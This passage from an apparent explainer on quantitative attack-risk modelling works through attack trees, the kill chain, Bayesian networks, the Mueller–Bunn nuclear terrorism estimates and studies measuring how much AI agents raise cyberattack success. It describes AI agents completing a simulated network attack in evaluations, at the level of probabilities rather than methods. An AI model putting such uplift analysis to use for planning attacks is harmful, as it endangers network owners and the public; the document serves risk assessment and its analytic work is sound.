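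0.05 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.026

Treating the routes as independent makes the total too high because it assumes the burglar can try again to enter the building after failing the first time. In general, if two routes have success rates a and b and share a first step with success rate s, the correct total is a + b − ab/s. If the entry rate is 2 percent, the total falls to 2 percent, because everyone who gets in can cut the safe open, so the second route adds nothing.

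A shared step has the opposite effect at an AND node. Suppose the burglar needs documents from two safes in the same building, and can open each in 40 percent of break-ins. The success rate for either safe alone is 2 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.04 percent, which is too low because it includes the 5 percent break-in rate twice. The correct figure is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent, which is 20 times higher.

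Wrongly assuming independence can cause a much larger error among the steps of a route than among the routes. However the routes depend on each other, the chance that at least one works is no lower than the best route's rate and no higher than the sum of the rates. For the single safe, that chance is between 2 and 3 percent. With n routes, assuming independence can't make the total more than n times too high. The Fréchet bounds for steps that must all succeed are much wider when the steps are hard, as the forty failures showed. An analyst with limited time should therefore look for shared causes among the steps of a route first, and then among the routes.

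The OR rule also assumes that the attacker has time to try every option. A burglar who can make only one attempt on the safe after breaking in succeeds at most 2 percent of the time.

### Whether one block stops an attack

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin describe an intrusion as a seven-stage "kill chain", a term they adapted from US military doctrine. Intruders research a target, prepare a malicious file, deliver it, get it to run, install lasting access, set up remote control and then pursue their aim, usually to copy data. Since intruders need every stage, Hutchins and colleagues argue that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, and that attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders.

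An attacker making a single attempt along a single route must get through all seven stages of the kill chain. If the defenders stop each stage 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, the attacker succeeds with a probability of 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent. If they always stop one of the stages, the probability is zero.

A real mitigation usually blocks one way of completing a stage, though, and leaves others open. From 2004 to 2010, Lockheed Martin's response team saw three main ways of delivering malicious files: email attachments, websites and USB drives. If each worked 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who tried all three would succeed at delivery 66 percent of the time. Blocking one completely would lower that to 51 percent.

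Attackers can also try again, and twenty independent attempts with an 8 percent chance each give an 82 percent chance of at least one success. Hutchins and colleagues expect persistent attackers to retry and adapt, but think that repetition can help the defenders. Attackers have to reuse tools to keep their costs down, and defenders learn from a failed attempt what to look for next time. In their example, defenders block an attack in December and discover a previously unknown exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. In March the attacker gets past the earlier defences with a new delivery method, but fails again because the attack uses the same exploit.

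If every failed attempt lets the defenders halve the attacker's chance on the next one, the chance of ever succeeding is about 16 percent, however many attempts follow. The difference between 16 and 82 percent depends on whether the defenders learn faster than the attacker. One series of attempts isn't enough to determine which side learns faster. An attacker who changes more than the delivery method each time also gives the defenders less to learn from.

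### Attack graphs and Bayesian networks

A tree can contain the same step on several branches, while a graph can show it once, with arrows to everything that depends on it. In an attack graph, the nodes are typically states the attacker might reach, and the arrows show which states make others possible. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of methods that use graphs whose arrows never form a loop, divides them into those that start from a feared event and work through its causes or consequences, as in a tree, and those that use Bayesian networks.

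In a Bayesian network, each node has a probability for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The single-safe example needs four nodes.

| Node | Depends on | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar is in the building | Nothing | 0.05 |
| Cutting works | Being in the building | 0.4 if inside, otherwise 0 |
| Burglar finds the combination | Being in the building | 0.2 if inside, otherwise 0 |
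| Safe is open | Cutting and the combination | 1 if either works, otherwise 0 |

Multiplying the probabilities along the arrows and adding up the cases in which the safe opens gives the correct 2.6 percent. This is the chain rule again, but each node's probability depends only on the nodes that point to it, so the analyst does not have to estimate how each step depends on every earlier one.

A node can also represent a hidden cause. In the earlier example of an agent that makes a good plan in one run out of ten, the analyst can add a node for the plan, with arrows to all three stages. The network then gives the correct end-to-end success rate, which multiplying the marginal rates did not. The analyst can also use the network to calculate the probability that the agent has a good plan, given that it passed the first stage.

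The analyst has to know that the hidden cause exists and supply its probabilities. Every missing arrow is an assumption of independence, as in a plain product. Adding all the arrows is seldom practical, because a step that depends on ten earlier yes-or-no outcomes needs 1,024 probabilities. Retries are also awkward, because an attacker who returns to an earlier step would create a loop, so the analyst has to add a new copy of the step for each attempt.

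### Mueller's twenty obstacles

The best-known dispute over this arithmetic concerns nuclear terrorism. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), the international relations scholar John Mueller listed 20 obstacles facing a group that tries to build a bomb from stolen nuclear material. He assumed that the group had a 50 percent chance of overcoming each one, which he called a heavy bias in the terrorists' favour. That gives a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of success per attempt. With a one in three chance per obstacle, which he considered somewhat more realistic, the chance of success falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion.

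Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, objected to Mueller's list of 20 obstacles. Allison argued that a group would have to complete some of the steps before it could try to acquire the material, so their probability is 100 percent for any actual attempt. Allison considered other steps unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country. Allison also disputed the assumption that the owners would notice a theft, because nobody had reported the stolen material missing in 18 documented seizures. Each obstacle removed from the list doubles the estimated chance of success, so if eight were already complete or unnecessary, it would be 1 in 4,096.

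Repeated attempts help little if each starts from scratch. A thousand attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance, give only a 0.1 percent chance of a success. But a group that fails at one obstacle may keep what it has already achieved, as an agent does when a failed attempt doesn't undo its earlier progress. If each try has a 50 percent chance, then with two tries at each obstacle the chance of overcoming all 20 is 0.75²⁰, or 1 in 315. With three, it is 7 percent. This is an extreme case, because some obstacles allow no second try. For example, a group that approaches the wrong smuggler may be arrested.

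The obstacles may also be correlated. Suppose one group in 100 is highly capable and overcomes each obstacle 90 percent of the time, while the other groups succeed just under half the time, so that the average is still 50 percent. A randomly chosen group then has about a 1 in 820 chance of overcoming all 20, nearly 1,300 times Mueller's figure. Almost any group that has overcome 19 obstacles is one of the capable ones, so its chance at the last is close to 90 percent. Mueller could reply that his 50 percent already refers to groups that have overcome the earlier obstacles, but that would make it a much stronger claim about the final obstacles than it appears to be.

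A group that knows it is incapable of such an attack will probably choose something else, so the groups that do try should be better than average. If half of those that tried were capable, the chance of success per attempt would be about 6 percent.

### Bunn's alternative

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) counts only groups that have decided to attempt nuclear violence and have some chance of success. He estimates how often they try, which route they choose, and how likely they are to succeed. In his numerical example, two such groups each have a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. The table shows his four routes.

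| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of acquisition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1 | | 0.20 |

The contributions add up because each attempt uses only one route. A group that could try all four independently would acquire something 57 percent of the time. Bunn multiplies the 0.20 by a 40 percent chance of turning the acquisition into a working weapon and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it:

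0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056 per attempt

If each attempt has a 5.6 percent chance of success and attackers make an average of 0.6 attempts per year, the yearly risk of a successful attack is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4 percent, and the risk over ten years is 29 percent.

Bunn's estimated chance of success per attempt is about 59,000 times Mueller's more generous estimate, even though Bunn's average success rate per step is lower. His three stage rates are 20, 40 and 70 percent, with a geometric mean of 38 percent, compared with Mueller's 50. The gap comes entirely from the number of steps, since Mueller has 20 obstacles. For these to give Bunn's result, a group would have to overcome each one 87 percent of the time. The two could therefore argue more usefully about how difficult one complete stage is, such as acquiring the material, than about the final probabilities.

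Bunn presents his inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. Halving both the chance of acquisition and the chance of building a working weapon lowers the estimated ten-year risk to 8 percent.

### What the historical record can settle

About a decade after Bunn's article, Downes and Hobbs (2017) reported in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* that no large-scale nuclear terrorism had occurred. Bunn's example gives a 71 percent chance of ten years without an attack, while Mueller's figures give almost 100 percent. A decade without an attack is therefore only 1.4 times as likely if Mueller was right, which makes it very weak evidence for him.

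Ten years without a nuclear explosion is stronger evidence against more alarming forecasts. Allison quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 estimated a 20 percent chance per year of a nuclear explosion, with American and European cities included. At that rate, the chance of going ten years without one would be only 11 percent.

The attempts provide even less information than the years. Bunn counts three to six known attempts at acquisition over the previous fifteen years. Six failures put the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate at 39 percent per attempt. That limit is compatible with both his model and Mueller's.

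Downes and Hobbs say that published estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from 1 in 3 billion to more than 1 in 2. The comparison mixes units, because Mueller's 1 in 3 billion is per attempt and Allison's estimate of more than 50 percent covers a decade. But converting Mueller's figure using Bunn's rate of attempts still leaves a difference of more than eight orders of magnitude. Downes and Hobbs conclude that there is too little relevant evidence to assign a meaningful probability, and recommend using the models to structure discussion and find the causes of disagreement.

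### Attackers who change their plans

Downes and Hobbs also object to modelling terrorists with event trees, in which analysts assign a probability to each event in a fixed sequence. Engineers developed these trees for systems like nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at predictable rates. Terrorists, unlike reactor parts, look for another method when one is blocked. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, which ultimately killed as many civilians.

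Bunn recognises that adversaries may adapt, but his model holds their choices fixed. Suppose better security halves the success rate of insider theft, from 30 to 15 percent. If the groups keep choosing the same routes, the overall chance of acquisition falls from 20 to 15.5 percent. If all those who would have tried insider theft turn to the black market instead, it falls only to 17 percent. A group that always chose the best route would have succeeded 30 percent of the time before the change. It would now succeed 20 percent of the time by a different route, so further improvements against insiders would not affect it.

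Downes and Hobbs therefore want the model to calculate the attacker's choices from the attacker's aims and knowledge. They also point out that an expert can't judge how likely a group is to use the black market without understanding the group's whole strategy, which the model is supposed to reveal. As an exception to the usual approach, they cite work by Morton, Pan and Saeger on nuclear smuggling, which models how to allocate resources against adversaries who respond. Such a model still needs assumptions about what the attackers know. For instance, smugglers can't avoid detectors if they don't know where the detectors are.

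The same problem affects estimates for AI agents. An evaluator may find that an agent takes one route and fails in 99 percent of runs, and takes another route in the rest. If a developer then blocks the usual route, those percentages no longer predict what the agent or its user will do.

### Models of AI-assisted attacks

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to the misuse of AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that current evaluations measure capabilities without clearly connecting them to real-world harm. A risk model can provide that connection by splitting the path to harm into steps, each with its own estimate. Since many AI risks have no historical precedent, the first estimates must rely heavily on expert judgement. The paper cites the NRC, which uses expert judgement to estimate nuclear power plant risks.

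*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a report from the non-profit organisation SaferAI, works this out for nine attack scenarios, which the team selected with four cybersecurity experts. For each scenario, the team

- divides the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods
- estimates the risk with little or no use of AI, from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, and represents it as a Bayesian network
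- chooses measurable indicators of how much AI helps an attacker
- maps those indicators to the factors in the risk model, to estimate the change that AI causes.

Analysts who start from attacks without AI can compare their baseline with real attacks, which is an advantage over stage trials. Suppose their step probabilities multiply to 1 in 100,000, but records suggest that such attacks succeed about once in 500 attempts. The analysts then know they have listed too many steps, missed a route or ignored dependence, and they can correct the model before adding AI. An evaluator whose agent has never completed the task can't make this check. The records can also be inaccurate, because victims may not notice an attack or may not report it.

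How experts convert indicators into probabilities is harder to check. An expert might look at an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark, then estimate how likely an attacker with that system is to complete one step of the attack. Two experts who agree on the score can still disagree about that probability. A benchmark also stops being informative once the strongest systems solve nearly all its tasks, because further improvement no longer changes the score.

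Small changes at each step can compound into a large one. If AI raises the success rate of each of five steps from 40 to 60 percent, the success rate of the whole attack rises from 1 to 7.8 percent. Errors compound in the same way. An expert who overestimates each step's success rate with AI by a fifth, at 72 percent instead of 60, gets a final figure about 2.5 times the correct one.

For one of the nine scenarios, SaferAI's team ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts separately estimated the effect of AI and then revised their estimates after seeing the group's answers. The team also experimented with using language models to produce estimates on a larger scale. One expert reviewed all the models' values for implausible ones, but such a review can't catch a believable value that is wrong by a factor of two. If the models share a bias, adding more models won't reduce it,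 and the error will recur at every step.

### Uncertainty about all the steps at once

Experts who can't give an exact probability for a step can give a range. Analysts can then run a simulation in which they draw a value from each step's range, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times to get a distribution for the whole attack's probability of success. The result can easily be wrong if they draw each step's value separately.

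Take an attack with five independent steps. The experts think that AI gives each step a success rate of either 20 or 60 percent, and consider the two equally likely. If the uncertainty at one step has nothing to do with the uncertainty at another, the expected success rate of the attack is 0.4⁵, or 1 percent. But the doubt may concern a single question, such as whether the AI system works as well outside a benchmark as inside it. Either all five steps then have a rate of 20 percent or all have 60, and the expected success rate is

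(0.2⁵ + 0.6⁵)/2 = 0.039

This is almost four times as high, although the range at each step is the same. The analysts should therefore draw an answer to the shared question first and use it for every step. When one benchmark score determines several step probabilities, those steps are likely to share the uncertainty about what the score means.

### Putting measured rates into a risk model

Risk models can include several routes, attackers and attempts, as well as a defender who notices the attack. They mostly lack counts of how often an actual agent completes a step, which stage trials provide. An evaluator can put those counts into the model, provided each node matches the conditions of the trials.

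In AISI's simulated network attack, the strongest models completed all 32 steps in about six of ten runs, but nobody was defending the network. Suppose defenders of a real network had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. The attack would get past them 19 percent of the time, and the success rate would fall from 60 to about 12 percent. If ten attackers made three independent attempts each, however, the probability of at least one success would be about 98 percent.

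The 5 percent chance of detection per step is a guess, and the answer is very sensitive to it. With a 2 percent chance, one attempt succeeds 31 percent of the time, and with a 10 percent chance, it succeeds 2 percent of the time. Changing the guess from 2 to 10 percent therefore lowers the success rate by a factor of 15. The uncertainty from the small number of runs is smaller, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, a factor of about three. More runs on the undefended network would do little to narrow the estimate, but runs on a network with defenders would replace the guess with a measurement.
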